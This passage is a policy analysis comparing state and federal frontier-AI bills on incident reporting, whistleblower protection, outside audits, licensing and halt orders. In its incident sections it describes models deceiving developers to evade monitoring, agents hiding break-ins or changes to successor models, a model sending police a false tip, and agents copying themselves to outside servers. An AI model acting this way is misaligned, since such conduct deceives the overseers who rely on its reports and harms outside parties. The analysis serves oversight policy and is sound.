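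A developer must publish a model report before or when it releases a model. In California, a smaller developer must report only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. The July FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to include risk assessments in the report, but only those it had made under a safety framework, which smaller developers don't need to have. It would also let a developer delay publication during a confidential release, as long as the Under Secretary for AI Security received the report on time.

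Internal-use summaries cover the months when only a developer's staff can use a model. California, New York and the July bill all call for one every three months. California lets the developer specify another "reasonable" schedule, while New York and the July bill require an official to agree to it. California and New York call for a summary of "any" assessment the company has made, so a company that made none could argue that it had nothing to send. The July bill calls for a summary of "an" assessment, which implies that the company has to make one.

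### What counts as an incident

The four texts below use the same term, "critical safety incident", for rather different events.

| Text | Theft of model weights | Loss of control | Model deceives its developer | Other trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | Counts if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
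| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Catastrophic harm | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Great American AI draft, June 2026 | Counts without harm | Counts without harm | Not listed | Failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures | 15 days from discovery | CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Counts without harm | Counts without harm | Same as California | Catastrophic harm | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Under Secretary for AI Security |

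All four cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Under the federal texts, developers must send that urgent report to a law enforcement agency. The state laws also allow them to send it to other suitable authorities.

The states' requirement of death or injury leaves a serious gap. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft in either state until somebody got hurt. If a model escaped its developer's control and caused $900 million of damage without injuring anyone, the damage would fall below the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic harm. The developer could then argue that it had no duty to report unless the model had also deceived it.

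Deception counts as an incident even if it causes no harm, but only under narrow conditions. The model must have deceived its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and the deception must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. An agent that altered its logs to hide a break-in at a power company would probably qualify, but one that hid a failed coding test probably would not. The developer makes the first judgement and has an obvious interest in deciding that the risk has not increased much. The June draft left out deception, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, and the July bill added it.

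When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. Suppose an engineer finds strong evidence of a reportable incident on 1 March, and an internal investigation confirms it on 20 March. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the report would be due on 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March and so had until 4 April. A federal bill from Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give companies seven days from discovery, according to PYMNTS.

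New York's rule seems better because it doesn't give companies a reason to investigate slowly. A 72-hour report can be short, since both states require only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The company can amend the report as it learns more. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but in both states the attorney general can fine only large developers for failing to do so.

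The November revision of FRONTIER adds recursive self-improvement as a risk category. If the revision keeps the July triggers, this category would make it easier to count an incident in which a research agent hid changes it had made to its successor. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill lists incident reporting among the subjects on which states could impose no new duties, but the revision would let a state keep a stricter rule. A developer would therefore have to check both federal and state rules, and the number of reports it has to file might change. The revision's federal deadlines may also differ from those in the table.

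### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

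Of the four texts, only California's was in force at the time. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the other two are proposals.

California's SB 53 requires reports only about models above its compute threshold. Anthropic has not published the training compute for Haiku 4.5, which is one of its small models. If that compute is below the threshold, the law encouraged Anthropic to report but did not require it to.

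Even if the model was above the threshold, the tip almost certainly wasn't reportable in California. It involved no theft of weights, no catastrophe and no known injury. The model deceived the police, but California requires developers to report deception only when a model deceives its own developer. The same would have been true under New York's law if it had been in force.

The federal proposals come closer, though they have the same compute threshold. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the case would depend on whether the false tip was a "loss of control", which the bill does not define. A regulator could argue that a model contacting the police without permission was out of control. Anthropic could answer that its staff could have stopped the model at any time but hadn't noticed what it was doing. The June draft would be easier to apply if the model had got past a safeguard, because a failure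 of risk-mitigation measures was enough.

Suppose Anthropic found the tip on 10 September and accepted that it was reportable. The July bill would have required a report to the Under Secretary by 13 September, and the June draft would have required one to CAISI by 25 September. The 24-hour rule would probably not have applied, because a tip marked as spam posed no imminent danger to anyone. It probably would have applied if detectives had believed the tip and were about to arrest an innocent person at gunpoint.

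Neither ordinary report would have gone to the Philadelphia police. Pennsylvania's attorney general could have received a report by opting in to the federal system, but neither text guaranteed that the police would hear about it. A reporting law should also make the developer promptly warn the owner of any outside system that its model has entered or misled, because the owner is often the only one who can repair the damage.

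### Late reports and late detection

The break-in at the German website is the clearest example of late reporting among the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Meta, because OpenAI officials kept quiet about it for weeks. A firm deadline would have helped, but only if the break-in legally counted as an incident. California's definition probably doesn't cover it, unless someone was injured or the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The broader "loss of control" trigger in the July FRONTIER Act would probably cover it.

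In Philadelphia, at least part of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip. A deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident can't shorten that part, and it gives a careless company more time than a careful one. A law could instead require developers to check a random sample of their agents' actions on outside systems each month and report the sample's size, so that officials could tell whether a company that reports no incidents has made much effort to find them.

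The summer's incidents increased pressure for a stricter law. Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied groups told Senate leaders in September that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". After the Hugging Face breach, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing AI systems to the July FRONTIER Act, which he had co-sponsored (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

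The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* welcomed the July bill's 72-hour deadline but pointed out that the government could see far more incidents than it could act on. Developers would have to report even a small loss of control, but the government could suspend a model only if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. That difference is reasonable, because officials need to hear about minor failures to spot a pattern, and one such failure doesn't justify taking a model off the market.

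### Protecting employees who speak up

A company can decide that an event isn't reportable, and its employees may be the only other people who know. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report violations of the law, but a dangerous AI project may be legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

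California's SB 53 partly addresses this problem by protecting employees who reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. They can report the danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But SB 53's protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A salesperson who came across a hidden break-in would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

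The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This matters because an employer can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

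FPF's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's law requires developers to register corporate information with the state, while California's has whistleblower protections. Officials can use the register to find out whom to contact at a developer, but it doesn't help employees who are afraid of being fired for reporting a problem.

The June federal draft would have banned retaliation against employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI laws, but the July FRONTIER Act dropped that section. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no "avenue" to report a violation. The objection is slightly too broad, because the bill would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident in confidence. But that channel wouldn't cover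 a developer that ignores its own safety framework, officials wouldn't have to review the reports, and nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing an employee who made one.

ARI's complaint was about the July text, not the November revision. Trahan has also supported a separate bill to protect whistleblowers, which Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced on 9 October. The bill would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at current or former workplaces under the FTC's jurisdiction, which should include most AI developers. Whether it would protect people who disclose a danger that breaks no law depends on how courts interpret "wrongdoing".

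### The dismissals at OpenAI

On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside group that tests frontier models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

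Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right, but even if Korbak's is, the case shows a gap in California's law. SB 53 lists the people to whom employees can safely make disclosures, and METR isn't on the list because it is a private organisation. If the researchers had also raised a qualifying danger with a manager, that conversation could be protected, and OpenAI might then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway.

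A federal law that relies on outside evaluators should protect employees who talk to them. Otherwise a developer could give evaluators full access to staff who are afraid to answer their questions. Developers have a legitimate interest in how employees send secrets outside the company. Congress could let them require a secure channel, provided that managers can't read the messages and employees can't be fired for minor mistakes in using it.

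### Secrets, lawsuits and paperwork

Developers object that reports could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. To address this, all four texts let a company redact sensitive passages from what it publishes. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The July FRONTIER Act, in the version LegiScan lists as H.R. 9925, improves on this by sending the unredacted copy to the Under Secretary. An official could then check whether a company had removed a trade secret or just an embarrassing test result. But the bill also lets developers redact anything needed to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". A safety framework consists largely of such mechanisms, so a company could try to black out most of it. Congress should limit these redactions to details that would help someone defeat a safeguard.

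Under these texts, incident reports never become public in full, but officials would publish anonymous totals. California's first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027, and New York's from 1 January 2028. Anonymity may be difficult with only about five leading developers, and removing every identifying detail may leave little for other companies to learn from.

The second objection is that a company that reports an accident gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. If reporting leads to a lawsuit and not reporting usually has no consequences, company lawyers will interpret the definition of an incident as narrowly as they can. Both states keep reports out of public records, which reduces this risk, but a court may still be able to order a company to produce its copy.

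Congress addressed this problem in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which bars plaintiffs from using a company's report as evidence but lets them use the underlying logs and emails. An AI law could do the same. The June draft has a broader protection, which would bar any government from using information that companies share with CAISI in its general work on testing and guidelines to regulate the activity concerned (U.S. House of Representatives). That makes sense for voluntary cooperation, but if it covered mandatory incident reports, a company could escape regulation by reporting an incident before regulators act.

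The third objection is that regulators will receive more reports than they can read. This could happen under the June draft, which counts any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a critical incident. OpenAI's Astra resisted 99.79% of one kind of attack in testing, so if attackers made a million similar attempts a day, about 2,100 would succeed. If an official needed half an hour to read each report, a day's reports would take 1,050 hours, or a full day's work for 131 people. Nearly all of the reports would describe the same weakness, and officials might miss one that described a different problem.

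The July bill removed that trigger, but severity tiers would solve the problem without losing the information. A developer could have 24 hours to report a danger to life, and 72 hours to report stolen weights, a model that had deceived its monitors, or an unauthorised entry into someone else's system. Developers would report smaller failures, such as ordinary jailbreaks, in a quarterly count with a few examples. The false tip in Philadelphia would belong in the 72-hour tier because it reached a police force, even though it did little harm.

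Tiers would work only if they covered smaller models too. A developer can tell the government that a model like Haiku has misled the police without writing a full safety framework for that model. The law could require any company that has trained a frontier model to report incidents involving any of its models, and apply the more expensive duties only to models above the compute threshold. Companies would still choose the tier for each event, so officials should be able to request the records for a random sample of events in the quarterly count and check that none were serious.

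## Requiring outside auditors

A developer's reports contain only what it chose to measure and write down. An outside auditor can check them, and each of the six companies in the Accord is due to hire one by 31 December. How far an auditor's approval can be relied on depends on what the auditor was required to determine.

### Three jobs called an audit

A developer might promise in its safety framework that staff can halt every copy of a model within ten minutes and will practise doing so every quarter.

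A *compliance audit* checks whether the company follows its framework. The auditor reads the drill records, interviews the duty staff, and might report that the company held three of the four drills it had promised. The company would have passed if its framework had included only one drill every five years.

A *controls audit* checks whether the safeguards work. The auditor might call an unannounced drill at three in the morning and time it. This requires access to running systems and permission to interrupt them.

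A *model assessment* checks whether the model itself is safe enough to use. This requires specialists, a lot of computing time, and access to the model without its outer safeguards. A developer could pass the other two audits with a model capable of defeating every control around it.

King compares a compliance audit to a professor glancing at an essay to check that it answers the question, which takes far less work than judging whether its argument is sound. A company can truthfully say it has "passed an independent audit" after either kind of check, so a law should require the auditor to state which questions the audit answered.

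### Who hires, who pays and who finds out

The July FRONTIER Act contains two of the three proposed designs for outside review. It would require large developers to hire an auditor, and very large ones to also hire an independent verification organization (a "verifier") licensed by the government. The third design, in the SAFE AI Act, would use government evaluators.

| Step | Hired auditor (July FRONTIER Act) | Licensed verifier (July FRONTIER Act) | Government evaluator (SAFE) |
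|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The developer | The developer, among licence holders | The government |
| Who pays | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules still to be written | The government, unless Congress charges developers a fee |
| Access | Necessary records, staff and systems; the developer can forbid copying | The same, in unredacted form; the report must state any limits | Works inside the company |
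| Who sees the result | The developer, then officials and the public in redacted form | The developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, then the public in redacted form | Commerce Department officials |
| After a bad finding | Recommendations, and a possible lawsuit for breaking the framework | A written response from the developer; urgent dangers go to the Commerce Secretary | The Secretary can block release |
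| How often | Every year | At least every six months | Before internal use and before release |
| Approval and removal | No licence, but the auditor must show competence | The Under Secretary grants and revokes licences | Federal hiring and dismissal |

The hired auditor mainly audits compliance, though the report must also assess the company's internal controls. This is more than the Accord requires, because the Accord sets no rules on access or competence. But a developer that had missed its drills could return to compliance by rewriting its framework to require fewer of them, as long as it stayed above the federal minimum and published its reasons within 30 days. The bill is also unclear about who may read the full report. Under one clause, officials receive a redacted copy, while under another, the Under Secretary receives an unredacted copy of anything the developer redacts. Congress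 should keep the clause that gives the Under Secretary the unredacted copy.

A verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. To get a licence, it must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods that the Under Secretary finds adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the verifier departs materially from its plan, loses its independence, or uses obsolete methods. A verifier also loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it recommended the right fix and the developer failed to make it.

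Suppose a verifier reports on 1 June that a developer's monitors miss too much. The developer has until 15 June to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier has another week to say whether that is enough. By 1 July the developer must send the Under Secretary its response and publish a summary of the findings. The model can stay in use throughout. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

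The bill does not plainly say that the developer must make the repair. It allows fines for a developer that fails to respond or lies in its response, and the Under Secretary can order another assessment to see what the developer has done. Bullock found much the same gap in the June draft. One sentence would close it by requiring a developer either to carry out the verifier's corrections by a set date or to persuade the Under Secretary that they are unnecessary.

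The verification duty would also start late. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August 2027. If the first licence were issued six months later, developers would have until about the end of February 2029 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until August 2029. The duty would never begin if no organization with spare capacity got a licence.

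Anthropic has its own version, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator that found such a danger on 3 March, in an assessment ending on 30 April, could therefore wait until 3 May to report it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the deadline runs from the moment the verifier reaches its conclusion, so the same danger would have to be reported by 6 March.

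MONITOR and the November revision of FRONTIER both keep verifiers, but the procedures above come from the July bill and may differ in the newer texts. Because MONITOR requires approval before release, a verifier's bad report could keep a product off the market.

### Evaluators inside the company

As Hashim and colleagues describe it, SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them. An evaluator working in the building can notice things a visitor would miss, such as a team that has stopped holding drills or a test that staff quietly ran again after a bad result. The developer also couldn't replace an evaluator it found too strict.

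The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants and limits how long each can stay, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Fees from the companies it regulates cover most of its budget. An AI law could copy both rules. A fee that every developer must pay to the government would give no developer leverage over a particular evaluator.

On-site evaluators also need a duty to follow up warnings and a superior who will notice if they don't. Federal examiners worked inside Wells Fargo for years while its employees opened accounts customers had not asked for. The examiners knew in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices, but their agency's review later found no evidence that they had looked into the cause.

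Government evaluators also answer to politicians. An administration in a dispute with a developer, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic, could press them for a harsh report, or for a lenient one if it wanted the model for itself. SAFE's sponsors promise due process, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. That could usefully include giving the developer the evaluators' written findings and recording any change a senior official makes to them.

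### What changed after Enron

Financial auditing has had the same problem for much longer. Before 2002, the managers of an American public company usually chose its auditor, and the company paid the fees. Enron, an energy company that hid billions of dollars in debt, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million in 2000 to audit its accounts and $27 million for consulting and other work. An Andersen partner who refused to approve the accounts would have put both sums at risk. The profession largely regulated itself, with firms reviewing one another's work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen had stopped auditing public companies by the following autumn.

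Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors chooses them. The act bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and requires the partner in charge of each audit to step aside after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes auditing standards and can fine or bar auditors. The board inspects audit firms with more than 100 public clients every year and other firms at least every three years. Fees on public companies and brokers fund the board.

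Research since then suggests that the inspections helped. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Act, and that these had been worse auditors than those that stayed. Their former clients became more likely to receive a warning that they might go out of business.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. The study compared auditors the board could inspect with those whose governments would not allow it. The first group gave more warnings about failing companies and reported more weaknesses in internal controls. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. This is better evidence than comparing the years before and after the Act, because the Act's other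 rules applied to both groups.

Audits nevertheless remain far from reliable. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits reviewed, although inspectors deliberately pick many riskier audits. The inspectors can be compromised too. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest firms, agreed to pay $50 million, partly because its staff had used leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The lists came from people who worked at the board or had left it for KPMG.

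### Where the comparison breaks

The biggest difference between financial audits and AI audits is that accountants have settled standards. Two competent auditors with the same invoices should arrive at nearly the same profit, because they follow detailed rules for how to count a sale or a debt. The July FRONTIER Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches", but none exist yet for frontier AI.

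The bill's standard for verifiers shows how much room that leaves. They must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model promises $50 billion in benefits and the catastrophe in question would cost $2 trillion. The verdict changes at this probability:

$50 billion ÷ $2 trillion = 2.5%

A verifier would approve the safeguards if it estimated a 1% chance of catastrophe and reject them if it estimated 4%, but no existing test can distinguish between those two levels of risk. The bill also does not specify whether a developer's own profits count as benefits.

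Congress could have verifiers check something easier, such as whether the developer's monitors caught a required share of planted attacks. King suggests that CAISI supply shared measurement methods while other officials do the licensing. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029. Spending some of that on common audit methods would probably improve audit quality more than licensing another verifier would.

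AI auditors would also have very few clients. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and Andersen still gave in to Enron. If two verifiers shared the roughly five developers in the bill's top tier, each developer would pay a third to a half of its verifier's fees. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, but that industry would provide most of their revenue.

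Liability rules differ as well. Investors can sue a financial auditor for a bad audit, though they often lose. The July bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few organizations would take the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but the bill would leave a careless verifier with little to fear except losing its licence.

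### How audits fail

King argues that competition will reward good verifiers, because no developer wants a verifier that charges more or is known to be slow or incompetent. But a developer may also prefer a lenient one. Under MONITOR, a verifier that cleared a model two weeks sooner would be worth $100 million to a company expecting the model to bring in $50 million a week, probably far more than the verifier's fee. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, concluded that British companies got better audit opinions by choosing when to change auditors.

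Banning fees that depend on the result does little about this, because a developer can hire someone else next year. American public companies must disclose a change of auditor within four business days, along with any recent disagreements. The July bill's verification section has no such rule. It should require the developer to explain a change of verifier and let the departing verifier give the Under Secretary its own account in private.

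The threat to revoke a licence would also be weak in such a small market. If one of two verifiers lost its licence, the other might be unable to take on its clients, and the regulator would have to choose between keeping a bad verifier and leaving those clients without one. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report each year on how many verifiers there are, how much work they can take on, and how independent they are.

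The shortage of qualified people affects every design. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The report's own credits illustrate the difficulty. Since working on it, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves can cause trouble even if nobody acts improperly, because an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient. A waiting period of a year or two before auditors can join developers seems sensible, though it would shrink the pool further.

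Auditors also depend on the developer for access. An evaluator who works by invitation may not be invited back after publishing a harsh report. The July bill would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing a verifier access. That helps against an open refusal, but an auditor can't ask for a record without knowing it exists. Employees often know which records exist, so their freedom to talk to auditors is very important.

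Even an auditor with full access can check only paperwork. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the French breast implant maker PIP for years while PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP staff hid the evidence before announced inspections, and TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants. An auditor who reads an AI developer's shutdown policy but never orders a shutdown could make the same mistake. A law can prevent this by requiring every audit to include some unannounced tests and a list of what the auditor tested and what it only read about.

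### A market of verifiers or government testers

Fathom, which promotes independent verification organizations, argues that no government can write perfect rules for a technology that changes this fast. It proposes that officials set the goal, license competing verifiers to work out how to test for it, and remove verifiers whose work does not hold up in practice. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom adds that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to tell it. Private verifiers could hire engineers at salaries the civil service can't match, and they could drop a useless test without waiting for a new regulation.

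Supporters of the July bill liked this for different reasons. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who sees outside evaluation as a quick way to build capacity and learn what companies do with models internally. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on audits, also backed the bill but wanted clearer auditing provisions.

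The case for government testers starts with the small number of AI companies, since competition among private auditors works best with many buyers and here there would be about five. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that private assessors would have to build their industry from scratch. The government already has CAISI, though it is small, and has access to classified information about weapons and hacking that few private firms could get. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate only that audits be mandatory and independent, a requirement that either government or private testers could meet.

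A field experiment in India suggests that who pays an auditor matters at least as much as whether the auditor is private. In the state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator instead assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. In the second year it also paid them for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

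Congress could keep Fathom's system of competing verifiers but not let developers choose their own. Every covered developer would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign each one a licensed verifier, and CAISI would repeat a sample of the tests. Verifiers whose results matched CAISI's would get more work, so they would compete on accuracy instead of on pleasing clients. With five developers each submitting two reports a year, CAISI could recheck parts of all ten reports.

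The Indian method worked partly because a second team could measure the same chimney. CAISI could similarly repeat a timed shutdown or count how many planted attacks a monitor misses. It could not check in this way whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 4%. For that judgement, the government would do better to have its own evaluators work alongside the verifier's and to publish any disagreement, with the dangerous details removed.

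## Enforcing a requirement: approval, halt orders, fines and liability

An auditor's finding that a developer's monitors don't work changes little if the developer may ignore it. A law can enforce its requirements by keeping a model off the market until a regulator approves it, letting an official order a halt when danger appears, fining a company for breaking a rule, or letting injured people sue.

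| Tool | Who must prove what | How fast it acts | What a court can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release (MONITOR) | The developer must show that the model is fit for release | Before the public can use the model | Normally, whether a refusal was reasonable on the evidence, and whether the regulator took too long |
| Halt order (July FRONTIER Act) | The Commerce Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk | As soon as the developer receives the order | At first, only constitutional claims; later, whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful |
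| Fine | The government must prove a breach | Months or years after the breach | The whole case |
| Lawsuit | The injured person must prove harm, its cause and, in most cases, carelessness | Usually years after the harm | The whole case |

### Approval before release

Under licensing, a developer can't release a model if the regulator is unsure whether it meets the requirements. This is most valuable when a mistake can't be undone, as when a company publishes a model's weights. But a slow regulator could delay releases considerably. The Food and Drug Administration aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months, while OpenAI now releases a major model roughly every ten weeks. At those rates, a developer would have about four newer models ready before the review of the first was finished.

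General administrative law would let a developer challenge a license denial in court, or ask a judge to order an overdue decision. But judges rarely overrule an agency on a technical question, and the model could be obsolete before they ruled. A licensing law therefore needs a deadline measured in weeks and a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic approval would let a dangerous model through whenever the agency was too busy to decide in time, so a quick hearing before a judge seems better.

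The July FRONTIER Act contains a much weaker requirement than licensing. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly statement of its owners, offices and contacts, and paying a fee. The government could not reject a complete statement on the grounds that the model was dangerous. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day, or less than $4 million a year.

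Opponents of licensing say that it protects the biggest companies, and OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 adds to their suspicion. If an application cost $10 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the application, while a laboratory with $20 million would spend half. Congress could reduce this problem by having the government pay for the first test of a small laboratory's model. Delay is harder to fix, because a company already selling an approved model can wait more easily than a rival with nothing to sell.

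Officials could also use approvals to reward friends, a risk Sacks warned about even with a voluntary review. It would help if officials had to explain their decisions in writing and developers could appeal them, but a developer that needs another approval in ten weeks may be afraid to appeal.

### Halt orders

Under a halt power, a developer can release its model unless the government finds a reason to stop it. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, sale or internal use. The order could cover only some uses, for example by stopping the developer from running a model as a hacking agent while letting hospitals keep using it.

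The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger were too close. If the developer waited as long as it could before asking for a hearing, the procedure would run like this:

- **Day 0:** The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once.
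- **Day 10:** Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing.
- **Day 40:** Last day for the Secretary to decide the case after the hearing.
- **Day 45:** The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one.
- **Day 135:** A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a standard the bill does not define. The Secretary could also choose the hearing officer. No court could review a provisional order during those 45 days, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If a company earns $50 million a week from the model, 45 days of sales come to about $320 million. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. The judge would decide whether the Secretary had considered the evidence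 and reasoned sensibly from it, which is easier for the government to show than the danger itself.

The power may reach further than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a large disaster. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster could be a year away. A developer would argue that Congress meant an emergency. The bill should specify how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

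Other proposals set the trigger differently. Under SAFE, the trigger would be "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, and the Commerce Secretary could also block a release. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced soon after the Hugging Face breach, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill covers systems deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm". This test is easier to meet than one of immediate danger, because a model can be capable of causing a disaster for years without coming close to doing so.

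Anthropic's draft bill would have the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. This would protect developers from a vindictive official, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Judges can issue a temporary order within hours, though they would have to weigh technical evidence quickly. Congress could let the Secretary's order take effect immediately but expire after seven days unless a judge confirmed it. That would be as fast as the July bill and remove most of its 45 days without court review.

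The July bill includes one strong protection against political misuse. Its halt procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order given substantially for that reason would be unenforceable. An official could still try to get around the clause by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a provisional order could put pressure on a developer for six weeks without the public knowing, although four committees of Congress would receive a copy within three days.

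### When a halt comes too late

A halt order works best on a model that runs only on its developer's computers. The July bill handles internal use fairly well because an order can cover research as well as sales. An order also applies automatically to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs after the order.

But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights, and it would not cover a model that a customer had already distilled. The Secretary could name the distilled model in a separate order only if it was a frontier model held by a frontier developer, and most distilled models are too small to qualify. If an agent had copied itself to a rented server in another country, the developer might be unable to obey the order.

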